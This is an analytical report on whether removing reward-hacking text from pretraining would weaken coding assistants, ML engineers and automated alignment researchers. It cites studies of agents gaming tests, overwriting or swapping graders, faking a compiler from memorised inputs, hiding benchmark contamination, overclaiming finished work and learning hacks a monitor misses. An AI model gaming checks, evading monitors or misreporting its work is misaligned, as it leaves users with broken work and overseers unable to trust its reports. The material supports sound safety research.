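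In August 2026 EleutherAI tested the effect of documents directly by training a version of Qwen3-8B, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, on about 70,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking and another 2,973 about weaknesses in EleutherAI's own graders. It then trained the model on ordinary conversations to restore lost coding and chat ability. With a prompt that asked for hacks and described the weak grader, the exploit rate rose from 0.9% to 2.1%. The model mostly used the same three kinds of exploit as the original Qwen, but more often, and did not pick up the more technical ones that the documents also described. Honest solutions fell from 15.3% to 7.9%, but the prompt asked the model to cheat and the training on documents had already damaged its general coding ability, so the drop doesn't show that reading about exploits makes a model a worse programmer.

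These experiments provide little evidence on whether coding skill depends on knowing exploits, because all the models started from ordinary pretraining and EleutherAI added knowledge of exploits instead of removing it. There are signs that finding exploits depends on coding skill. Llama models were much worse than Qwen at finding exploits on request, and the smallest Qwen model, which missed many types of exploit, also tended to write honest programs that failed on unusual inputs. A model that programs well but has never read about exploits could probably still find some by reading the grader's code. If so, filtering would reduce both a coding assistant's skill and its cheating by less than people might expect.

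### Finding faults in benchmarks

OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks are a good example of valuable work that depends on seeing how a test differs from its purpose. The February 2026 audit covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had already checked. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

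The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a problem from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail the tests. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for features outside the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

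OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then ran the tests and examined the repositories, and a researcher made the final decision. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

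A reviewer can find an overly strict test by comparing it with the task description, which takes careful reading but no special knowledge of reward. Tests that check too little are harder to notice, because the reviewer has to imagine a wrong program that would pass. Accounts of reward hacking describe many such programs. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% on the agents' route. OpenAI's agents presumably had ordinary, unfiltered pretraining, yet they were weakest at the part of the audit where reward-related text should help most. A filter might make this weakness worse, though such text may not teach the skill very well.

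The February audit also gives a reason to filter, because every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI advises developers to keep benchmark problems and solutions out of training data, which is a narrow version of the filter Tice proposes. With that filter, an assistant would score lower on those benchmarks without becoming any worse at programming. But here too, it is hard to separate text that gives away answers from text that programmers need. While solving one task from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called `edit_only` from the framework's release notes and worked out that the hidden tests would check for it. Django programmers need those release notes, so no sensible filter would remove them.

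### Would a filtered assistant cheat less?

A coding assistant is better if it games tests less often, and this gain could outweigh becoming moderately worse at writing tests. The size of the gain depends on how often agents game tests now and how much of that gaming comes from pretraining text.

Current agents often leave users with work that looks finished but isn't. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects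 over 25,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. The name is too strong, because an honest agent that built each feature separately and failed to connect them would have the same gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. SpecBench does include flagrant cases, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. Stronger models also had smaller gaps. They probably know more about graders, so ignorance of graders is unlikely to be what keeps the gap small.

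Data from everyday use mostly concern inaccurate reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. About nine in ten episodes created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 work reports. When users challenged such a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. Overclaiming is related to gaming a test, since both make unfinished work look finished, but neither study measured how often agents set out to game a test.

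Filtering probably wouldn't reduce any of this by much. EleutherAI's roughly 73,000 concentrated documents raised the exploit rate by 1.2 percentage points, even with a prompt that asked for exploits, and realistic post-training removed most of the effect that Hu and colleagues saw. Removing a small amount of similar text scattered through the training data would probably change behaviour less. Developers can also address the behaviour directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports experiments in which a small Qwen model could overwrite the tests that scored it. The best interventions, which included penalties for detected hacks, kept hacking from rising significantly, and the model performed about as well as one trained without the loophole. Results varied between training runs, and the penalties depend on a monitor that misses some hacks.

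Better tests might also reduce hacking. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that Gabor and colleagues found more hacking on ambiguous tasks with defective checks. In the paper's own experiments, telling agents not to fake missing software components reduced the faking but did not stop it. If defective checks lead to more cheating, an assistant that is good at repairing tests removes some of the opportunities to cheat, so a filter that weakened this skill would cancel part of its own benefit.

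Removing working code from a coding assistant's training data would do more harm than good, because the filter would also remove a lot of ordinary test code and would probably make the assistant only slightly more honest. The assistant would lose much less if the filter removed only written accounts of exploits and the details of particular benchmarks. It would mainly get worse at reviewing code and designing tests, and a developer could make up for some of that by describing the common tricks in the assistant's instructions, as Yang and colleagues did for their detector.

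## What would a machine-learning engineer lose?

A machine-learning engineer would probably lose more than a coding assistant would. Few programmers ask an assistant for a script that scores a language model, but engineers who post-train models routinely write such scripts and use the scores for training. Most other stages of building a model have little to do with reward, so the loss would be limited to a few kinds of work.

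### Which stages depend on reward

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the whole process of building a model, from cleaning web pages to running the finished model. Beam is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with about 501 billion parameters. The table sorts the stages of such a process by how much they depend on knowledge of reward, as inferred from what each stage involves.

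| Stage | What the engineer does | Role of reward knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining infrastructure | Keeps thousands of processors running and finds out why jobs crash | None |
| Data preparation | Collects, cleans and mixes text | Incidental |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chooses example answers and trains the model to imitate them | Incidental |
| Evaluation | Picks or builds tests and decides whether to trust the results | Large |
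| Reinforcement learning | Sets up sampling, scoring and updating, then watches the run | Large |
| Environment building | Writes tasks for the model to practise on, with a way to score each one | The job itself |
| Reward modelling | Collects human preferences and trains a model to predict them | The job itself |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how much of the company's own work its models do, gives an example of infrastructure work. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work doesn't require knowing what a reward is, and general machine-learning knowledge survived Geodesic and Redwood's filter, so a filtered model could probably do it too.

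Data preparation is less clear-cut. Reflection AI had a language model score thousands of sample documents in each subject from 0 to 4, and used the scores to compare filters. If $\bar q$ is the average score of a set of documents and $r$ is the share of tokens that a filter removes, the filter's efficiency is

$$e = \frac{\bar q_{\text{kept}} - \bar q_{\text{all}}}{r}$$

A filter that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average score from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5, while removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. An engineer who tries hundreds of filters and keeps the highest-scoring ones may end up with text that the judge overrates, which is reward hacking even though it involves no reinforcement learning. But Reflection AI also trained a series of small models to test each change to the data mixture, and accepted a change only if it reliably saved compute.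 An engineer who followed that procedure would probably catch a bad judge without having read about reward hacking.

Engineers need to understand reward for the later stages of training, which are no longer a small part of building a model. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 processors in just under four weeks, then used about 10,500 of the same type for four weeks in its main reinforcement learning run. A faulty grader in a run of that size wastes a lot of expensive computing time, even if it took only an afternoon to write.

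Some environments are also harder to build than others. Beam's reinforcement learning covered software engineering, terminal use, maths and science, competitive programming, web search, professional knowledge work and general tool use. For competitive programming, an engineer can rely mostly on ordinary software testing. Professional work is harder because software tests can't establish whether a memo is good. The engineer has to write a marking scheme for a language model to apply, and anticipate how a model in training might satisfy the scheme with a bad memo.

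### A reinforcement learning task, step by step

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Older methods usually train an extra model to predict how much reward to expect, and compare against that prediction.

Suppose an engineer wants a small model to get better at arithmetic, and one of the training questions is 17 × 24. The correct answer is 408. The engineer samples four answers and scores them with a grader that gives 1 if "408" appears anywhere in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The program then calculates an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

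$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this group, both are 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working, ending in 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| A slip in the working, ending in 398 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A different slip, ending in 418 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
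| "It is 398, 408 or 418" | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only the first answer had scored 1, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so that answer would have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, and an engineer has to decide which version suits the task.

The program then updates the model to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely. To limit how far one update can go, it often stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, which is 0.60 for a token that started at 0.50. Many engineers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

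The calculation is correct, but the fourth answer is a list of guesses, and training reinforces it as much as the correct working. After enough updates, the model may answer every question with a list. All four answers in a group then score 1, so the engineer's chart shows a perfect reward even though the model can't multiply. Because the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from that question.

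To catch this in time, the engineer needs a second measure that plays no part in training. Here that could be a stricter grader that accepts only a single final answer. These invented figures show how such a run might go:

| Training step | Mean reward | Score on the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The two scores rise together until step 100. Over the next 100 steps, the reward rises by 16 points and the strict score by only 6, so the engineer should stop at step 200 and read some answers. The reward is still rising at step 300, so someone who watched only the reward would keep that model, even though it is worse than the one from step 100.

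Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *MLS-Bench*, which gives AI agents machine-learning research problems and tests each solution in several settings. In some runs, the researchers hid one of three settings and used automated search or further training to improve the score on the other two. The visible scores held steady or rose, while the hidden score fell.

Sometimes no strict check is available. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a set of medical conversations in which part of the reward was for sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear. Code cannot separate a kind answer from a flattering one, so an engineer would have to suspect that the reward favours agreement and read the conversations with that in mind.

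### Which steps need the removed text?

A filtered model that codes well could probably write a working GRPO program if given the formula. Sampling answers, averaging scores and dividing by a standard deviation require only ordinary programming and school statistics. The update rule comes from reinforcement learning in general, so the model could learn it from work on robots and board games, provided the filter kept that text.

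The filtered model would have more trouble with the decisions around the program. Without the explanations, it might not know that GRPO exists, which variant to choose or what settings usually work. Without accounts of reward hacking, it would be less likely to realise that a grader which searches for "408" will accept a list that contains it. General machine learning teaches people to keep some test data out of training, so the model might still plot the second curve. But when the curves separated, it might spend a day adjusting the learning rate before it suspected the grader. This is a guess, since nobody has given the task to a filtered model.

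Two experiments with ordinary models suggest different answers about how much written knowledge helps. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation as skills for agents. On a benchmark of post-training, agents with these skills consistently did better than agents with only a command line. Lyu and colleagues saw only modest gains when they gave their agents detailed derivations from the relevant papers or background from textbooks. They concluded that the agents had the knowledge but struggled to use it.

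The difference may come from the tasks. Lyu's agents had to invent a better method, while the agents in *AutoTrainess* had to do a known kind of work well, which is closer to what most engineers do. All of these models had ordinary pretraining, so the extra text partly repeated what they had already been trained on. A model trained without any text about graders might gain more from the extra text, and would presumably do worse without it.

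### How many benchmark tasks involve reward?

Some popular benchmarks of machine-learning engineering barely test knowledge of reward. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) describes MLE-bench as a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, in areas such as image recognition, language and tables of data. The agent prepares the data, trains a model and submits predictions. Few of these tasks, if any, are likely to need knowledge of reward models or reward hacking, so a filtered model could do well on MLE-bench and still be unable to run a post-training job.

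*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, one processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on a chosen test. Its 28 tasks pair each of four models with each of seven tests. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Before post-training, the models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few examples in the prompt, so much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. These results are from March 2026 and are already out of date. LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *PostTrainBench*, lists the newer MiniMax M3 at 37.1%.

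None of the 28 tasks requires reinforcement learning, and the agents rarely used it. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and none trained a reward model. Only the Claude agents tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, always after fine-tuning and with a simple check for correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and scored 16.4%, while Opus 4.6, which scored highest, used it in 3%. An agent trained without any text about GRPO could apparently have matched the best result of March 2026.

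That may change, because Rank and colleagues expect that agents will need reinforcement learning, copying from stronger models or new methods to reach the developers' scores. They also suggest that agents find supervised fine-tuning easy because it is so common on the internet, and therefore in pretraining data. If they are right, a model's skill at a method depends on how much of its training data covers that method, and a filter that removed most text about GRPO would make the harder half of the benchmark even harder.

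A filter could also accidentally damage a model's ability to do fine-tuning. The agents fine-tuned their models with one of two software libraries. One of these, TRL, began as a library for reinforcement learning on language models, and its fine-tuning tool sits alongside its tools for GRPO and reward models. A filter that dropped whole code repositories would remove examples of the fine-tuning tool too, even though fine-tuning hardly involves reward.

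The clearest count comes from MLS-Bench, which has 140 tasks in 12 areas. Four of its 18 language-model tasks, or about 3% of the benchmark, are about reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one, the agent tries to improve on the advantage formula above. In another, it looks for a better way to normalise rewards before calculating the advantage. A careless filter might also damage performance on another 13 tasks, which cover reinforcement learning in general. Including them brings the share to about 12%.

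Even these tasks don't test the skill most at risk, which is building graders, repairing them and deciding whether to trust them. Lyu and colleagues locked the scoring code and let agents change only the component under study, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by rewriting the test. PostTrainBench also forbids agents to modify the scoring code. These precautions make the benchmarks reliable, but they also make them poor measures of what an engineer would lose to a filter.

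### Knowing a benchmark well enough to avoid it

Even a narrow filter like Tice's could do harm at the evaluation stage, because an engineer needs to know a benchmark's contents to keep them out of the training data. Rank and colleagues show part of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 prepared a model for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The agent wrote a filter that rejected training examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the test. It may have remembered the names or looked them up, but an agent that knew nothing about HumanEval would have had less reason to check for them.

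GPT-5.1 Codex Max made the opposite mistake on BFCL, a test of how well models call software tools. The public BFCL dataset has a subset labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent often trained on them without noticing. This looks more like ignorance of one badly labelled dataset than reward hacking, which is how Rank and colleagues classify it. A filter that removed text about benchmarks would make such mistakes more common.

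The same knowledge also helps agents cheat on purpose. Rank and colleagues had a language model check the newer runs, and it flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Twelve of the flags came from 84 runs of Opus 4.6, which once tried to hide copied problems by adding a suffix to the function names. However, in the most common form of cheating, the agent loaded the test data from the internet. A filter on pretraining text would not stop this if the agent could go online. Removing benchmark details would therefore probably cause more accidental contamination in evaluation work without preventing much deliberate contamination.

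### A simple estimate of the loss

The overall loss can be estimated from the share of tasks that need reward knowledge and the fall in success on those tasks. If $p$ is the share, $u$ the unfiltered model's success rate on those tasks and $f$ the filtered model's, then

$$\text{overall loss} = p \times (u - f)$$

If 10% of tasks need reward knowledge and success on them falls from 60% to 30%, the overall success rate falls by 0.10 × 30 = 3 percentage points. All three inputs are illustrative. The next table shows the overall fall for other shares of tasks, including those from the benchmarks, with a large and a small fall in success on those tasks.

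| Share of tasks | Where the share comes from | Loss if success falls from 60% to 30% | Loss if success falls from 60% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | MLS-Bench, reinforcement learning for reasoning | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% | Illustration | 3 points | 1 point |
| 12% | MLS-Bench, all reinforcement learning | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 33% | Sonnet 4.6's use of GRPO in PostTrainBench | 9.9 points | 3.3 points |

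The last row is probably too high for current work, because Sonnet chose GRPO for those tasks without needing it. The formula also leaves out any loss on the remaining tasks. In the 10% case, if success on the other 90% of tasks fell by one point, the total loss would rise from 3 points to 3.9.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats tasks as separate and equally valuable, while a company that builds a model needs every stage to work. If each project includes one reward task that has to succeed, and the success rate on that task again falls from 60% to 30%, the number of successful projects halves, even if that task is only one in a hundred. In practice someone usually notices the failure and tries again, so the actual loss would be somewhere between the formula's 3 points and a halving. It would be closer to 3 points if failures were obvious, but a hacked reward looks like success,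 so people may not notice the failure until later.

Two measurements would replace the invented inputs. First, an AI company could sort a sample of its agents' tasks by stage and count how many required building, repairing or judging a grader. Weighting the tasks by the computing time at stake would be better, since a run like Beam's depends on a few decisions about reward. Second, giving a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models the same reward tasks would measure their success rates. These tasks could include finding the flaw in a grader or choosing which version of a model to keep from a run like the one above.

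Testing those tasks directly would also take far fewer attempts than measuring the overall average. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), researchers would need about 42 attempts per model to detect a fall from 60% to 30%, but about 4,200 to detect a fall in the overall rate from 60% to 57%. The first experiment would take fairly little compute once the two models existed. MLS-Bench has 140 tasks, which are almost certainly too few to detect the loss.

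### What AI companies have at stake

A difference of a few points matters commercially because AI companies now rely on their own models for much of this work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

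OpenAI says that by its own measurements it has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. All these figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead.

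A filter would also hardly affect the work behind some of Anthropic's most impressive results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. People had written the checks in advance, so Claude only had to pass them.

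Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to the judgement an engineer needs when a reward goes wrong. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, for example while working out why a model scored badly on a benchmark, and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its staff. But the same kind of test, limited to sessions about graders, could be used to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

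OpenAI's figure gives a rough idea of the scale. A fall in success from 60% to 57% means 5% fewer successful tasks. If effort is spread evenly over tasks, OpenAI would lose the useful output of about 0.16 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 155 a day in an organisation of 1,000 researchers. An agent-workday may be worth much less than a human one, and the 3-point fall is illustrative. The calculation also leaves out the most expensive case, in which an engineer misses a hacked reward and a company trains the wrong model for four weeks on thousands of processors.

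## What would an automated alignment researcher lose?

Of the three jobs, alignment research would be the hardest for a model trained on filtered data, because it is partly the study of how reward goes wrong. A programmer needs to know about graders only occasionally, and a machine-learning engineer only at a few stages of a project. An alignment researcher may spend a whole project on why a model games its reward, and the filter would remove most of what people have written on that question.

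Research on reward hacking involves recognising it in transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), building test models that show it, designing training that discourages it, and judging whether a proposed fix works. Nobody appears to have given any of these tasks to a model trained without text about reward. Most of the experiments below used models with ordinary pretraining, and the rest filtered out other kinds of text, so any conclusion about removing text about reward is an inference.

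### Anthropic's test of automated researchers

The most detailed account of automated alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August of that year. Chen and colleagues built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a literature survey and a table of earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks. Agents could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

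For each benchmark $b$, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score $s_b^0$ and a perfect score of 1 the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}, \qquad \text{score} = \left(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n\right)^{1/n}$$

A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent scored by the geometric mean therefore can't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

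For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

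Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea but never saw a result, while the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each one. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winner's score. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

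In this study, people had already defined each failure, chosen the measures and built most of the defences against gaming them. If filtering had left the agent knowing little about reward hacking, it could still have relied on people for much of that thinking.

### Which failures and methods involve reward?

Only one of the ten failures is defined in terms of reward. The table sorts all ten by how much a researcher needs to know about reward to understand them. The sorting is a judgement based on the study's definitions and benchmarks.

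| Failure | Role of reward |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The failure itself |
| Sycophancy | A common explanation is that training rewarded agreement |
| Power seeking | Some benchmarks use text adventures in which a rewarding choice can be harmful |
| Deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty | Not needed to define the failure, but sometimes part of its cause |
| Jailbreaks, prompt injection, privacy violation, social bias | Little or none |

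The methods appear to involve even less reward knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning was the main technique in 56% of the 1,601 proposals. Reinforcement learning was rare, because it doesn't fit easily into 30 minutes on one processor. However, another 28% used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In the work on power seeking, 95% of the methods used it.

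The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has a reward model hidden inside it. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to answer $a$, and $\pi_0(a)$ the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO treats the following quantity as the answer's score:

$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

It then puts the two answers' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, their scores are about +0.07 and −0.07, and the formula gives the better answer a 53.5% chance of being preferred. Further training widens the difference between the scores. Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their 2023 DPO paper *Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model*, so a filter for text about reward models would very likely remove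 it, along with many DPO tutorials.

A researcher without DPO would still have other options. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes runs on sycophancy in which the agents could use only certain techniques. When they could use only supervised fine-tuning, on any data they liked, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing self-distillation, in which the model learns to match its own answers from a version of the prompt without social pressure, raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the figures suggest that losing a family of methods can greatly reduce how much of the gap a researcher closes. Self-distillation has little to do with reward, though, so a careful filter would leave it in place.

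### Recognising reward hacking in transcripts

Some reward hacks are easy to see, such as a program that overwrites its own tests, but others look like ordinary work. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* that models often exploit loopholes implicitly, for example by using accidental patterns in the training data. Someone reading such a transcript won't notice anything wrong unless they already suspect that the grader can be exploited.

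A model trained without examples of a bad thing would plausibly be worse at recognising it, and older research on toxic language supports this. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered web text. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic language, but also made them worse at identifying it. The models that identified it best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

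Later work has looked for alternatives to plain removal. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined filtering with other changes, such as rewriting harmful text in a safer context and tagging harmful passages. The rate of successful attacks on the model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. That result measures the combined effect of these changes on the model's behavior, so it gives little evidence about recognition. But it shows that developers can make a model safer while still training it on a version of the harmful material.

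Toxicity is an imperfect analogy for reward hacking. Toxic language is often recognisable from the words alone. Whether an output is a reward hack depends on how it relates to a task and a grader, so careful reasoning may help more in recognising one, and remembered examples less. Longpre's filter also removed toxic language itself, whereas a filter for reward-related text would mostly remove descriptions of hacking. Many real examples would remain in ordinary code, such as functions with special cases that exist only to pass a test, because nobody has labelled them as hacks.

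A current model can also follow a definition in its instructions. For example, Yang and colleagues' detector for unfaithful work reports used a list of known failures. A filtered model might use such a list almost as well as a current model.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognize a text as medical but had trouble telling the branches of medicine apart. This suggests that a filtered alignment researcher would have the most difficulty telling one kind of fault from another. It might notice that a transcript looks odd but mistake reward hacking for carelessness. That error would matter because the usual remedy for carelessness is more training, which makes hacking worse if the grader is faulty.

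### Building models that hack on purpose

To test a fix for misalignment, researchers need a misaligned model. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, gave a pretrained model knowledge of hacking strategies through synthetic documents or prompts. They then trained it in some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to hack, which led it to also cooperate with malicious actors and pretend to be aligned.

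A filtered researcher would struggle to write those documents. Hu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write theirs. A model that had never read about reward hacking could expand on a summary, but its documents would probably cover a narrower range of hacks, and the test model would then be a poor substitute for real models.

Other test models need less of this knowledge. Anthropic's AuditBench is a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, used for comparing auditing techniques. A filtered researcher could implant a behaviour unrelated to reward simply by training a model on examples of it. Tests for motives are harder to design. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model can produce the right output for the wrong reason. It mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded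 for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The paper's test gives a model contrasting beliefs to find out whether it is seeking reward. A researcher would have to think of reward-seeking as a possible motive before designing such a test.

### Designing training: the example of GRAFT

GRAFT, a method published in October 2026, illustrates what a researcher needs to know at each stage of a project. It confines what a model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters that developers can delete afterwards. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed it for cases where a monitor catches some hacks and always misses others (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*).

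In one of Ward and colleagues' toy environments, a small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1 point for a correct answer. Because of a deliberate flaw, it also earns 0.1 points for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers took reward away from flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently, so it kept hacking the reward without being flagged.

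GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged. Ward and colleagues freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Answers that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters, while flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength. During training, the researchers also run the model on separate tasks with only the retain adapter, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter, which they delete after training.

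GRPO's advantage formula changes slightly, because flagged answers no longer count towards the group's average. Suppose a group contains an honest solution, a flagged hack and two failures, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The three unflagged answers have an average reward of 1/3, and the standard deviation of all four rewards is 0.5.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight for the retain adapter | Weight for the forget adapter |
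|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +1.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| Flagged hack | +1.33 | 0 | +2.67 |
| Failure | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Failure | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The retain adapter learns from the honest solution and the failures, and the weights on these samples add up to zero, as in ordinary GRPO. An undetected hack would count as an honest solution and update both adapters, so GRAFT could still fail. Ward and colleagues suggest several reasons why it often doesn't. One is that a model that already earns full reward from a detectable hack gains little by finding another.

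A researcher who had never read about reward hacking could have reached part of this idea. Economists have long known that people distort a measure when their pay depends on it, and Ward and colleagues cite a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Training separate parts of a network on separate data comes from research on localising knowledge, which doesn't depend on reward either. The researcher would find it harder to anticipate that punishing detected hacks can teach a model undetectable ones. Ward and colleagues could draw on earlier reports of this problem, including models that learned hacks too subtle for a judge to notice and models that fooled a judge by impersonating it. Without those reports, a researcher would probably propose the obvious solution of penalising detected hacks and consider the problem solved.

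Ward and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle. The model has to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returns its solution and the function that tests the solution, and the model gets full reward if the solution passes. It can therefore swap the test for one that always passes, delete the check that each number is used once, or substitute an easier puzzle. The monitor catches only the swapped test.

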